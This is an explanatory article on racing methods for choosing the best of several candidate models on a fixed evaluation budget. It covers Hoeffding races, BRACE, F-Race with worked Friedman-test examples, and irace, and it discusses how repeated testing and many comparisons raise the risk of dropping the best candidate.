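# Racing methods for choosing among candidate models on a fixed evaluation budget, and the independence assumption behind them

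## What is a race between models, and why not test every candidate in full?

A race is a way to choose the best of several candidate models without testing all of them in full. The tester runs every candidate on the same test items, one at a time, and drops a candidate as soon as its scores show that it is very unlikely to be the best. The remaining tests go to the candidates that are still hard to tell apart. Machine learning researchers named the method in the early 1990s, when the candidates were small prediction models and processor time was the scarce resource. The method works for anything that can be run and scored, including versions of a language model with different safety training, prompts, and classifiers that flag misuse.

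### The selection problem

Someone choosing a model usually has a finite set of candidates and a supply of *items*, which are single test cases such as questions, requests or data points. An *evaluation* consists of running one candidate on one item and scoring the result. Each evaluation takes time or money, and the budget is the number of evaluations that can be run. The aim is to find the candidate with the best expected score, which is its average score over all the items it could be given in use, most of which nobody has seen yet.

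In *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002), Birattari, Stützle and colleagues use pizza delivery to illustrate the problem. A shop collects orders for 30 minutes, and the delivery boy then has a short time to plan a route past all the customers. He plans it with a metaheuristic, a general-purpose search method whose settings the user must choose. Every half-hour brings different addresses and a different number of customers. He wants the settings that will give the shortest routes for future orders, but he has only past orders to base his choice on.

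Past orders are good evidence about future ones only if the same process generates both. Birattari and colleagues therefore assume that each half-hour's orders are drawn from the same unknown probability distribution and that no draw affects another. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The assumption is reasonable for the pizza shop but doubtful when items follow patterns over time.

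The formal statement needs few symbols. Write θ for a candidate, i for an item and c for the cost of the result, here the length of the route, so that lower is better. Chance enters in two places. One is the choice of item, with distribution $P_I$. The other is the candidate's own behaviour, with distribution $P_C$, since a metaheuristic makes random choices and two runs on the same item can end differently. (A language model that samples its answers has the same property.) The expected cost averages over both:

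$$C(\theta) = \int\!\!\int c \; dP_C(c \mid \theta, i)\; dP_I(i)$$

The inner integral is the average cost over many runs on one item, and the outer integral averages that cost over all items. The best candidate is the θ with the smallest C(θ), or the largest if higher scores are better. Nobody knows the two distributions, so the tester has to estimate the integrals from a sample of items.

### Why equal testing wastes the budget

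Birattari and colleagues find three faults in what they call the brute-force approach, running every candidate on every item of a large test set and picking the one with the best average. First, the tester must fix the number of items beforehand and has no rule for choosing it. Too few items give unreliable averages, and too many waste computation. Second, the tester has no rule for how many times to run each candidate on the same item, although the results vary from run to run. Third, a candidate that is plainly bad after twenty items is still tested as many times as the two or three that might be the best.

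Racing addresses the last fault directly, and the other two largely disappear with it. The number of items no longer needs fixing, because the race goes on until the evidence or the budget runs out. As for repeated runs, a single run on a randomly drawn item is already an unbiased estimate of C(θ), and a short calculation shows why one run per item is the best use of a fixed number of evaluations. With N items and r runs on each, the variance of a candidate's average is

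$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}/r}{N}$$

where the two terms measure how much scores vary between items and between runs on the same item. Suppose that the two are equal and that the tester can afford 100 evaluations of a candidate. Running 20 items five times each then gives three times the variance of running 100 items once. The calculation takes new items to be nearly free, as Birattari and colleagues do. Where each item needs an expert to write or label it, repeated runs regain some of their value.

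A race produces a sequence of candidate sets, each contained in the one before:

$$\Theta_0 \supseteq \Theta_1 \supseteq \Theta_2 \supseteq \dots$$

A race starts with all the candidates. At each step, the tester draws a new item, runs every surviving candidate on it, and adds each result to that candidate's record. The tester then compares the records with a statistical test and permanently removes the candidates judged inferior. The race ends when only one candidate survives, or when running the survivors on the next item would exceed the budget. In the second case, the tester picks the survivor with the best record.

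Suppose, in an invented example, that ten candidates share a budget of 5,000 evaluations. Equal testing gives each candidate 500 items. A race might instead drop five candidates after 100 items and three more after 300. The first 100 items use 1,000 evaluations, and the next 200 use another 1,000. The remaining 3,000 evaluations go to the last two candidates, which end with 1,800 items each. The race therefore compares these two on more than three times as much data as equal testing would, within the same budget.

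### When is the evidence sufficient?

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, normally that the things being compared do not differ. The tester calculates how probable results at least as extreme as those observed would be if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects it if that probability falls below a small threshold, the *significance level*. This level equals the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so at 0.05 that chance is one in twenty.

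Suppose two candidates differ in their results on only six items, and the same candidate wins all six. If the two were equally good, each of these items would be a coin toss, and the chance that one of them wins all six would be 2/64, or about 3%. That is below the 0.05 level, so the tester drops the loser. After five wins out of five, the chance would be about 6%, so the tester keeps both.

In a race, dropping the best candidate is a worse mistake than keeping a bad one too long. Keeping a bad candidate uses up some evaluations, but a dropped candidate never runs again, so the mistake can't be corrected. The probability of dropping the best candidate is also higher than the significance level, because the tester checks the records after every item and each check is another chance to drop it wrongly.

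### Hoeffding races

The name and the basic algorithm come from Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races* (1993). Their method keeps a running average for each candidate and puts an interval around it that very probably contains the candidate's true average. A candidate leaves the race when the top of its interval, its best plausible score, lies below the bottom of the leader's, which is the leader's worst. (Maron and Moore work with errors, where low is good, so their version is the mirror image.)

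The width of the interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the true average lies within a distance ε of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the scores have a range of B instead, ε is multiplied by B. The inequality assumes only that the scores are independent and have a known range, and this generality makes the intervals wide. With n = 500 and δ = 0.001, ε is 0.087, so the observed averages of two candidates must differ by more than 0.174 before their intervals separate. For example, one candidate could get 80% correct and the other 62%. Because ε shrinks only with the square root of n, separating two candidates that differ by two percentage points takes about 38,000 items.

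The δ in the formula is the chance that one interval is wrong at one moment. A race with m candidates and n items involves nm intervals, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. To hold the error of the whole race below Δ, Maron and Moore therefore set δ = Δ/(nm). For ten candidates, 500 items and Δ = 0.05, that makes δ one in 100,000 and widens the final interval from 0.087 to 0.110. They call the resulting bound extremely pessimistic. It adds up the chances as if the errors never overlapped, but they do overlap, because a candidate's average after 401 items is almost the same as after 400.

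Their experiments used models that store the training data and predict from the nearest stored points. They raced 95 such models on 972 data points for a task in which a robot arm had to learn a form of juggling. Testing every model on every point would have taken 92,340 evaluations. The race took 15,637, about a sixth as many, and left six models. On a task about predicting pool shots, the race saved only about a tenth of the evaluations, taking 22,095 instead of 24,605, and 75 of the 95 models remained. In all six test problems, the model that full testing would have chosen was among those left at the end.

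How much computation a race saves depends on how widely the candidates differ in quality. If a few are clearly better than the rest, most of the others drop out early. The race saves little when all are about equally good, because it ends up testing every candidate in full. A Hoeffding race often ends with several candidates whose averages are too close for their confidence intervals to separate, so it may narrow the field without identifying a single best model.

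The guarantee was looser in these experiments than in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality needs a true bound on the range of the errors, but prediction errors on a task like the robot arm have no natural maximum. Maron and Moore explain in *The Racing Algorithm* (1997) that they estimated the range B by adding a few standard deviations to the average error, which does not guarantee a true bound. They also waited for about 30 data points before dropping any model. The two papers report identical results but describe the error setting differently. The earlier paper gives 1% as the permitted error for the whole race, while the later one gives it as the permitted error for a single interval.

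The "true average" in these experiments is the average over the 972 points at hand, not the expected score in the formal statement. A model can be the best on those points partly by luck, and this becomes more likely as more models take part. Maron and Moore advise testing the winner again on data not used in the race.

### Comparing candidates on the same item

Hoeffding races run all candidates on the same items but don't use this overlap, because they compute each candidate's interval from its own scores alone. Much of the spread in those scores comes from differences in item difficulty, since some items are hard for every model and others are easy for all.

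Experimenters deal with such disturbances by *blocking*. *Randomized block designs*, a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, gives the example of engineers comparing four treatments of silicon wafers in a furnace whose runs differ slightly. Putting each wafer in a separate run would obscure differences between treatments. The engineers can instead put one wafer of every treatment in each run and compare the treatments within a run, where conditions are the same. In a race, an item corresponds to a furnace run, and a *block* is the set of scores of all surviving candidates on one item.

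Comparing candidates item by item can greatly reduce the number of items needed to tell them apart. Suppose one candidate answers 80% of items correctly and another 76%, with both right on 75% of items, only the better one on 5%, only the weaker one on 1%, and neither on 19%. Treating their scores as two unrelated averages gives a difference with a variance of 0.342 per item. Subtracting the scores item by item first gives a variance of 0.058, because the difference is zero wherever the candidates agree. Establishing the four-point gap therefore takes about a sixth as many items.

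In *Efficient Algorithms for Minimizing Cross Validation Error* (1994), Moore and Lee built this idea into a race called BRACE, for "blocking race". For every pair of surviving candidates, BRACE tracks the average and variance of the differences in their errors. It then uses Bayesian statistics, starting from an uninformative prior, to calculate a probability distribution for the true difference. BRACE drops a candidate when the probability that it beats some rival by more than a small margin γ falls below δ. Moore and Lee set both values to 0.001. The margin ends races between near-identical candidates, which could otherwise run to the last item without a result. If two candidates are exactly identical, the difference is always zero, and BRACE can drop one of them after perhaps ten items.

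With 20 models on a juggling task, BRACE needed 882 evaluations where exhaustive testing needed 19,440, and it found the same best model. The same Bayesian approach without blocks needed 2,558. Maron and Moore later compared the methods on the six problems of the first paper, counting evaluations as follows:

| Task | Every model in full | Hoeffding race | Bayesian race | Bayesian race with blocks |
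|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot juggling | 92,340 | 15,637 | 15,483 | 1,839 |
| Protein structure | 471,675 | 349,405 | 204,466 | 4,431 |
| Building energy use | 461,916 | 121,400 | 47,689 | 19,445 |
| UK power market | 19,950 | 13,119 | 9,318 | 5,422 |
| Pool shots | 24,605 | 22,095 | 11,138 | 1,409 |
| Artificial data | 47,500 | 25,144 | 1,158 | 906 |

Blocking saved the most work on several of the tasks where Hoeffding races had done worst. It cut the work to about a seventeenth on the pool shots and to less than a hundredth on the protein data. But the blocked protein race chose a model whose error exceeded the best model's by 0.05 standard deviations of the output, the largest such loss in the comparison. The slower Hoeffding race still had the best model among its 60 survivors.

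The Bayesian races are faster partly because they make the additional assumption that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Maron and Moore concede that such a race has no formal proof of correctness and will sometimes discard a good model early when the errors have another shape. This can happen with right-or-wrong scores. The two candidates above, at 80% and 76%, agree on 94% of items, so there is a 54% chance that they agree on all of the first ten. The observed variance of their score differences is then zero, and BRACE would treat the two as equal and might drop either. Requiring a minimum number of items before the first elimination reduces this danger but makes the race somewhat slower.

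By the mid-1990s, a tester could choose between a race that assumed almost nothing about the scores but ignored the blocks, and one that used the blocks but assumed a normal distribution. Birattari and colleagues designed F-Race to combine the advantages of both. It ranks the candidates within each block and applies the Friedman test, which uses only those ranks.

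## How does the Friedman-test race decide which candidates to drop?

F-Race decides in two stages. After each new item, the tester applies the Friedman test to all the surviving candidates to check for good evidence that any of them differ. If there is, the tester compares each candidate with the leader and drops those that are significantly worse. Otherwise all the candidates stay and the race moves on to the next item. Both stages use the candidates' ranks on each item, so the size of a candidate's advantage doesn't matter.

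### One step of the race

In the notation of Birattari and colleagues, n candidates are still in the race and the tester has reached item k. (In Hoeffding's formula n stood for the number of scores. Here it stands for the number of candidates.) The step goes as follows:

1. Run all n candidates once on the new item.
2. Rank their results within the block, giving 1 to the best. Candidates that tie share the average of the places they occupy, so two that tie for first and second place get 1.5 each.
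3. Add up each candidate's ranks over all k items. Write $R_{lj}$ for the rank of candidate j on item l, and $R_j$ for the candidate's rank sum.
4. Calculate the Friedman statistic T from these ranks.
5. If T is large enough, compare every rank sum with the leader's and drop the candidates that trail by too much.

The statistic is

$$T = \frac{(n-1)\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(R_j - \frac{k(n+1)}{2}\right)^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_{lj}^2 - \frac{kn(n+1)^2}{4}}$$

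The null hypothesis is that every ordering of the candidates within a block is equally likely. If so, each candidate's rank sum should be about k(n+1)/2, because the average rank in a block is (n+1)/2. The numerator measures how far the actual rank sums are from that value. The denominator measures how much the ranks vary within the blocks, which depends only on n and k unless there are ties.

If the null hypothesis is true, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the number that determines the distribution's shape. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when T is above the value it would exceed only 5% of the time under this distribution. The approximation is rough when there are few items and few candidates.

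A rejection means only that at least one candidate tends to do better than at least one other. To find out which candidates to drop, the tester compares each one, j, with the leader, h. Candidate j goes if

$$\frac{|R_j - R_h|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2k\left(1-\dfrac{T}{k(n-1)}\right)\left(\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_{lj}^2 - \dfrac{kn(n+1)^2}{4}\right)}{(k-1)(n-1)}}} > t_{1-\alpha/2}$$

Here α is the significance level, normally 0.05, and $t_{1-\alpha/2}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. Birattari's (2003) program for running the race, *race.R*, uses (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Multiplying the square root by the t value gives the *critical difference*, how far a candidate's rank sum may trail the leader's before the tester drops that candidate.

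The term T/(k(n − 1)) measures how consistent the candidates' ranking is across items, on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when the candidates finish in the same order on every item, because T then reaches its maximum of k(n − 1). The critical difference gets smaller as the ranking becomes more consistent.

### A worked example

Four candidates, A to D, have run on six items. Suppose that the tester has decided to hold the first test after the sixth.

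| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank sum | 8 | 11 | 18 | 23 |

If the candidates did not differ, each rank sum would be about 6 × 5/2 = 15. The actual sums deviate from 15 by −7, −4, 3 and 8, and the squares of these deviations add up to 138. In the denominator, the squared ranks on each item add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, which makes 180 for six items, and subtracting 6 × 4 × 25/4 = 150 leaves 30. So

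$$T = \frac{3 \times 138}{30} = 13.8$$

With three degrees of freedom, the threshold at the 5% level is 7.81. T is well above it, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis and goes on to the comparisons with A, which has the lowest rank sum. The expression under the square root is

$$\frac{2 \times 6 \times (1 - 13.8/18) \times 30}{5 \times 3} = 5.6$$

Its square root is 2.37. The t value for 15 degrees of freedom is 2.13, so the critical difference is about 5.04. C trails A by 10 and D trails A by 15, so the tester drops both. B trails A by 3, so it stays.

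Suppose the budget is 60 evaluations. Testing all four candidates on the first six items used 24, which leaves 36 for A and B, or 18 more items each. If neither is dropped before the budget runs out, both will have run on 24 items. Equal testing would have given each of the four candidates 15 items.

At the next test, the tester ranks the survivors again on all items, including the old ones. B came third on item 4 because C beat it there. With C gone, B moves up to second on that item, and its rank sum falls from 11 to 10. A candidate's ranks therefore depend partly on which others are still in the race.

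The critical difference also depends on the other candidates' results, which can cause the test to drop a strong runner-up. Suppose C finishes third and D fourth on all six items, while A and B are equally good and first place on each item is a coin toss between them. If A wins five of the six, the rank sums are 7, 11, 18 and 24. T is then 17, and the critical difference shrinks to 2.46 because C and D are so consistent. The tester drops B for trailing A by 4. Two equal candidates will split six items five to one, or more unevenly, 22% of the time (14 of the 64 possible sequences). If B were actually very slightly better than A, this single test would drop the best candidate in nearly 11% of races. The 5% significance level applies to the joint test of all the candidates and doesn't limit the risk of wrongly dropping any one of them.

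A very early test is even riskier. If four candidates finish in the same order on the first three items, T is 9, which is above the threshold, and the critical difference is zero. The tester would drop every candidate but the leader, even though two equally good candidates at the top have a one-in-four chance of finishing in the same order on all three items. Users of F-Race therefore set a minimum number of items before the first test. Balaprakash, Birattari and Stützle (2007) set it at five in *Improvement Strategies for the F-Race algorithm*.

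### Why ranks?

The usual alternative is a paired t-test, which takes the difference between two candidates' scores on each item and checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be due to chance. Birattari and colleagues concede that it detects differences more easily than a rank test when the scores follow a normal distribution, and that it tolerates moderate departures from normality. With plenty of data, the distribution of single scores hardly matters, because averages of many scores are close to normal.

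The advantages of tests that assume normally distributed scores may not carry over to a race. A race saves the most computation by dropping bad candidates early, so it needs a test that is sensitive after only a few items, when average scores may not be close to normally distributed. A rank test makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It takes more calculation, but that hardly matters when running the candidates takes far longer.

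Ranking also deals with items of unequal difficulty, and more thoroughly than BRACE does by subtracting scores. Suppose one candidate plans delivery routes of 20.0, 31.0 and 45.0 km on three evenings, and another plans routes of 20.4, 31.5 and 45.9 km. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.9 km as the routes get longer, so subtracting scores gives the most weight to the evening with the longest routes. Ranking records only that the first candidate won on all three evenings, so every item counts equally, even if one is scored in kilometres and another in minutes.

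The disadvantage is that ranks ignore the size of each win. Suppose A beats B by one point on nine items and loses by twenty on the tenth. A has the better rank sum, 11 against 19, but its average is 1.1 points worse. The race is formally meant to find the candidate with the best average, so here the ranks favor the wrong candidate. If a twenty-point loss reflects a serious failure, the tester should compare averages as well, or race with t-tests from the start.

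### Pass or fail

Many tests of language models have only two outcomes, such as a right or wrong answer, so ties are common. If three of four candidates pass an item, they share places 1 to 3 and each get rank 2, while the fourth gets rank 4. If only one candidate passes, that candidate gets rank 1 and the others each get rank 3. The gap between a pass and a fail is 2 in both cases, and with n candidates it is always n/2. Rank sums therefore order the candidates the same way pass counts do, so the leader by rank is also the leader by average score.

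Items that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, add nothing to either half of the formula for T. What remains is a statistic known as Cochran's Q, after the statistician William Cochran:

$$Q = \frac{n(n-1)\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{n}(G_j - \bar{G})^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{k} s_l\,(n - s_l)}$$

$G_j$ is the number of items that candidate j passes, $\bar{G}$ is the average of the $G_j$, and $s_l$ is the number of candidates that pass item l. The tester compares Q with the same chi-square threshold used for T.

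Suppose four candidates are tested on 100 items. All four pass 70 items and all four fail 10. Of the other 20, exactly three candidates pass each of eight items, and exactly two pass each of the remaining twelve. A passes 87 items, B 85, C 79 and D 77. The average is 82, the squared deviations add up to 68, and the denominator is 8 × 3 + 12 × 4 = 72. So Q = 12 × 68/72 = 11.3, which is above 7.81. The critical difference is about 6.7 passes, so the tester drops C and D, which are 8 and 10 passes behind A, and keeps B, which is only 2 behind.

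In a Hoeffding race with a 5% chance of error for each interval, two candidates would have to be 27 points apart after 100 items for their intervals to separate. F-Race can drop a candidate over a gap of 8 points because the 80 items on which all candidates score the same add no noise to the comparison. It is also riskier, because its critical difference is only approximate.

If all the candidates agree on every item so far, the numerator and denominator are both zero and T is undefined. Birattari's program drops no candidates in that case, whereas BRACE might.

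### When two candidates remain

With only two candidates, a rank says no more than who won, and the Friedman test becomes very simple. If one candidate has won w items and lost l, and they have tied on the rest,

$$T = \frac{(w-l)^2}{w+l}$$

and the 5% threshold is 3.84. As RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, notes, this is equivalent to the *sign test*, the coin-toss calculation from the previous section. The chi-square approximation is poor when there are few wins to count. Four wins out of four give T = 4, which is above the threshold, though two equal candidates have a 12.5% chance of such a run. It is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly until there are a few dozen decisive items.

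Birattari's program switches at this point to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes account of how large the wins are. The test ranks the differences between the two candidates' scores by size, regardless of who won, and adds up the ranks of each candidate's wins. Suppose one candidate wins eight items out of ten, and its two losses are the narrowest results. The sign test counts only wins and losses, and two equal candidates would produce a split at least this uneven in about 11% of cases. In the Wilcoxon test, the two losses rank 1 and 2 out of ten, and equal candidates would produce a result at least this one-sided in about 1% of cases. So the sign test would keep both candidates, and the Wilcoxon test would drop the one that won only two items.

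Outside racing, Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* likewise recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers and the Friedman test with follow-up comparisons for more than two.

With pass/fail scores, every win has the same size, so the Wilcoxon test again only counts wins and losses. The two candidates from the previous section score 80% and 76%. The better one alone is right on 5% of items, and the weaker one alone is right on 1%. Over 200 items, the expected result is ten wins and two losses for the better one. This gives T = 64/12 = 5.3, which is enough to end the race.

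One line in this version of the program can drop the wrong candidate when the program is reused for such scores. When the Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference, the program keeps the first candidate on the list if the median difference in cost is below zero, and the second otherwise. But two candidates that agree on more than half of the items have a median difference of exactly zero, so the program keeps the second even when the first has won. Comparing the average costs instead fixes the problem.

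### The 2002 experiment

Birattari and colleagues tested F-Race on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They generated 400 random maps, each with 300 to 500 cities. The candidates were 256 configurations of an ant colony algorithm, in which simulated ants build routes step by step and leave a trail on the good ones, making later ants more likely to follow them. The configurations combined four possible values for each of four parameters: the number of ants, how fast trails fade, and the weights ants give to trails and to distance.

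The experimenters first ran every configuration once on every map, for ten seconds each, which took about 12 days. They stored the 102,400 results in a table so that simulated races could look them up instead of computing them again. They could then repeat each race 1,000 times, with the maps in a different random order each time. Every race had a budget of 1,280 runs, equivalent to 3.5 hours of computing. Testing every configuration on each map would have used up that budget after five maps. At the end of each race, they tested the winner on ten maps that the race had not used.

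They compared F-Race with two races that used paired t-tests. One made no allowance for the number of comparisons. The other used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. On average, the races ended like this:

| Race | Candidates left | Maps seen by each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| F-Race | 7.9 | 77.9 |
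| t-tests without correction | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| t-tests with Bonferroni correction | 253.8 | 5 |

The corrected race dropped only about two of 256 configurations before its budget ran out. If the correction covers 255 comparisons with the leader, each is tested at a significance level of about 0.0002. After five maps, a configuration is then dropped only if its average difference from the leader is at least about 13 times the standard error (the typical size of the random error in that average), and very few configurations are worse by that much that consistently.

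F-Race dropped candidates much sooner. Its survivors accounted for roughly 600 of the 1,280 runs, so the other candidates had run on only about three maps each when they were dropped. This is probably partly because the two tests estimate random variation differently. A paired t-test uses only the two candidates being compared, so after two maps it has one degree of freedom, and the difference must be 12.7 times its standard error to drop one. F-Race estimates the variation from all the candidates together. With 256 candidates and two maps, it has 255 degrees of freedom, and the required multiple is 1.97. This pooling speeds up the early rounds, but it also endangered candidate B when C and D were so consistent.

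The configurations chosen by F-Race found significantly shorter routes on the unused maps than those chosen by either rival, at the 5% level. The paper doesn't report how much shorter, so the practical gain could be small. The 1,000 trials also reshuffle the same 400 maps and 256 configurations, so they provide little evidence of how F-Race would do on a different problem. The authors decline to claim that F-Race is better than other races in general.

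F-Race was also compared with a method called Cheat. In each trial, Cheat ran all 256 configurations on every map that F-Race had reached and chose the one with the best results. Cheat averaged about 19,950 runs, or 55 hours of computing, compared with 1,280 runs and 3.5 hours for F-Race. The two methods' winners did not differ significantly on either a Wilcoxon test or a t-test.

This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. A test can miss a real difference if the difference is small or the data are noisy. To show equivalence, the experimenters would have had to choose a margin in advance, say 0.1% of the route length, and show that the plausible range for the true difference lay inside it. The paper gives no such range. But each comparison used 10,000 pairs of results, which would probably have been enough to reveal a large difference. The experiment is good evidence that F-Race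 lost little on this problem while doing about a fifteenth of the work.

The averages hide what a single race looks like. *The Racing Method*, a tutorial chapter on Birattari's program, prints the log of a race between 162 configurations of an optimization algorithm, with 45 items available and a first test after the fifth. The first five items took 810 runs, and the first test then removed 110 configurations at once. After all 45 items, 13 were left and the race had used 1,742 runs. Testing everything in full would have taken 162 × 45 = 7,290. (The chapter gives 3,240, but that was the budget.)

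The lead changed several times in this race. Configuration 140 led at the first test, number 34 led one item later, and number 32 eventually won. A tester who picked the leader after five items would have chosen a different configuration. The first test removed the clearly weak configurations and kept the eventual winner. But the 13 survivors were still statistically indistinguishable at the end, and the program picked number 32 only because it had the best record among them.

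### Iterated F-Race and irace

F-Race can only choose among the candidates it starts with. When the candidates are combinations of settings, the tester has to decide which ones to enter, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Six parameters with five values each make 15,625. Balaprakash and colleagues proposed drawing a modest number of combinations at random, racing them, and using the survivors to decide where to sample next. They called this *iterated F-Race*.

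Each new candidate starts from one of the survivors, with better survivors picked more often. With three left, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The procedure then draws a new value for each parameter from a normal distribution centred on the chosen survivor's value. After every race, the spread of these distributions is multiplied by $(1/N)^{1/d}$ for N candidates per race and d parameters. With 64 candidates and six parameters, it halves each time. The search thus moves from wide exploration to fine adjustment. The old survivors run again alongside the new candidates, so a good configuration isn't lost when the search moves on. In tests on three optimization problems, the two changes together reportedly saved many evaluations without much loss of quality.

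The best-known implementation is a free R package called irace. According to *The irace Package* (López-Ibáñez, Pérez Cáceres and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a description of the parameters, a set of training items, and a small program that runs one configuration on one item and returns a score to be minimized. The package then runs the race. Its developers still maintain it, and the package index R-universe (2026) lists a release from April 2026. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) describes the same procedure for tuning machine-learning models, where an item is a portion of the data held back for testing.

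According to *Non-Elitist Selection Can Improve the Performance of Irace* (2022), the number of races in irace is 2 + log₂ of the number of parameters, rounded down, so six parameters mean four races. Before each race, irace divides the remaining budget equally among the races left. With 2,000 evaluations and four races, the first race may use 500. If it stops after 440, the second may use 520, a third of the remaining 1,560. A race also stops early once only a set minimum number of candidates remain, because the next race needs several starting points. Users can replace the Friedman test with a t-test.

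A new configuration could win a race on a few favourable items and displace one that had done well on many. The *elitist* version of irace, a later addition, prevents this by keeping a survivor from earlier races until the new configurations have run on the items it has already been tested on. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) explains that a configuration should have to do well over a series of items and not win by chance.

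*irace-evo* (2025), which extends the package with a language model that rewrites the algorithm's code, warns that irace may find no significant differences if the training items are too simple or too similar. The configurations it returns may then do badly on harder or more varied problems. With pass/fail scores, for example, an item that every candidate passes uses as many evaluations as any other but adds nothing to Q.

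## How often does a race throw out the best candidate?

F-Race can drop the best candidate far more often than its 5% significance level suggests, even when every item is an independent draw from the same distribution. This happens because it repeats the test after every item, compares many candidates at once, and uses ranks that depend on which other candidates are still in the race. Each problem has a remedy, but the remedies require extra items.

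### Testing after every item

A test at the 5% level, applied once, gives a false alarm one time in twenty. In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often false alarms occur when an experimenter compares two equally good treatments in matched pairs and tests after every pair. In a race, a pair is the two candidates' scores on one item. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reprints their figures.

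| Items so far | False alarms, normally distributed scores | False alarms, wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The last column is lower because a record of wins and losses can't reach the 5% level in fewer than six items. Its first entry can be checked by hand. Within ten items, the sign test rejects only if one candidate wins the first six (probability 2/64), or wins eight of the first nine with its single loss among the first six (12/512). These probabilities add up to 5.5%. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) extends the column to 150 items, where the risk is about 26%.

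Ten separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The risk is lower when one growing experiment is checked ten times, because each check reuses most of the data from the previous one. But the risk keeps growing with more checks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives it as 53% after 1,000 checks and 100% if the checks continue forever.

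With pass/fail scores, only decisive items, those that one candidate passes and the other fails, count towards these figures. If two candidates agree on 94% of items, it takes nearly 1,700 items to get 100 decisive ones, so the risk builds up slowly.

A false alarm between two equally good candidates does no harm, but one can eliminate the best candidate when a rival is almost as good. The race is about equally likely to drop either of them, so the risk to the best is close to half the figure in the table, or nearly 19% after 100 items with normally distributed scores. The risk falls quickly as the gap between the candidates widens. If the better candidate wins 60% of decisive items instead of 50%, the chance that the tester drops it within the first ten falls from 2.7% to 0.6%.

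The simplest remedy is to look less often and use a stricter significance level at each look. Pocock calculated that for ten equally spaced looks, a level of 1.06% at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. For 20 looks, the level is 0.75%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had arrived at almost the same figure for ten looks in 1974 and stressed that the plan for a trial must specify the number and timing of the looks.

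Pocock illustrates the stricter rule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, which he treats as if it had five planned looks, each tested at the 1.58% level. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and in 23 of 67 on the other. That difference is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but not at the 1.58% level, so Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

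A race over 500 items could follow the same plan by testing after every 50. irace has one setting for the first test and another for the interval between tests. A bad candidate may then run on up to 49 more items than necessary. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that frequent testing also raises the chance of detecting a real difference, which in a race means dropping more of the worse candidates.

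### Many candidates at once

Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their scores are independent and normally distributed. If the tester picks two of them beforehand and compares them once, a given one of the pair will be significantly behind 2.5% of the time. In a race, however, the tester compares every candidate with the leader, which here is just the luckiest one. A given candidate will then be significantly behind about 13% of the time after a single round of comparisons.

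If all ten candidates are equal, the Friedman test usually stops the tester before these comparisons. But one or two plainly bad candidates are enough to make the test significant, and it then no longer protects the good ones. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, note the same weakness in a closely related procedure. When all candidates but one are equal, the risk of finding a false difference among the equal ones can exceed the stated level.

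The Bonferroni correction would restore the protection. With ten candidates, the best one faces nine rivals, so the tester divides 5% by nine and tests each comparison at the 0.56% level. The required lead grows from 1.96 standard errors to 2.77. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, dropping a candidate then typically takes twice as many items. Correcting for all 45 possible pairs would take even more items and is unnecessary, because a mistake between two inferior candidates doesn't matter. *MARS (2026)* similarly objects that the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up to the Friedman test that applies one threshold to all pairs, often misses real differences when there are few datasets.

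Researchers who design races often choose not to correct for multiple comparisons. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), whose method *CAPO* races prompts for language models, explain that a correction makes the test more conservative, so the race drops fewer candidates early. Dropping candidates early is how a race saves evaluations, and the Bonferroni race of 2002 dropped almost none early. As a different safeguard, CAPO drops a prompt only when the number of significantly better rivals exceeds the number of places for survivors, so one lucky rival can't eliminate a good prompt by itself.

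There is also an argument that dropping the best candidate does little harm, because the rivals most likely to beat it are nearly as good. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, accept this for a comparison of two candidates, but warn that with more candidates, mistakes between clearly different ones may also become more likely.

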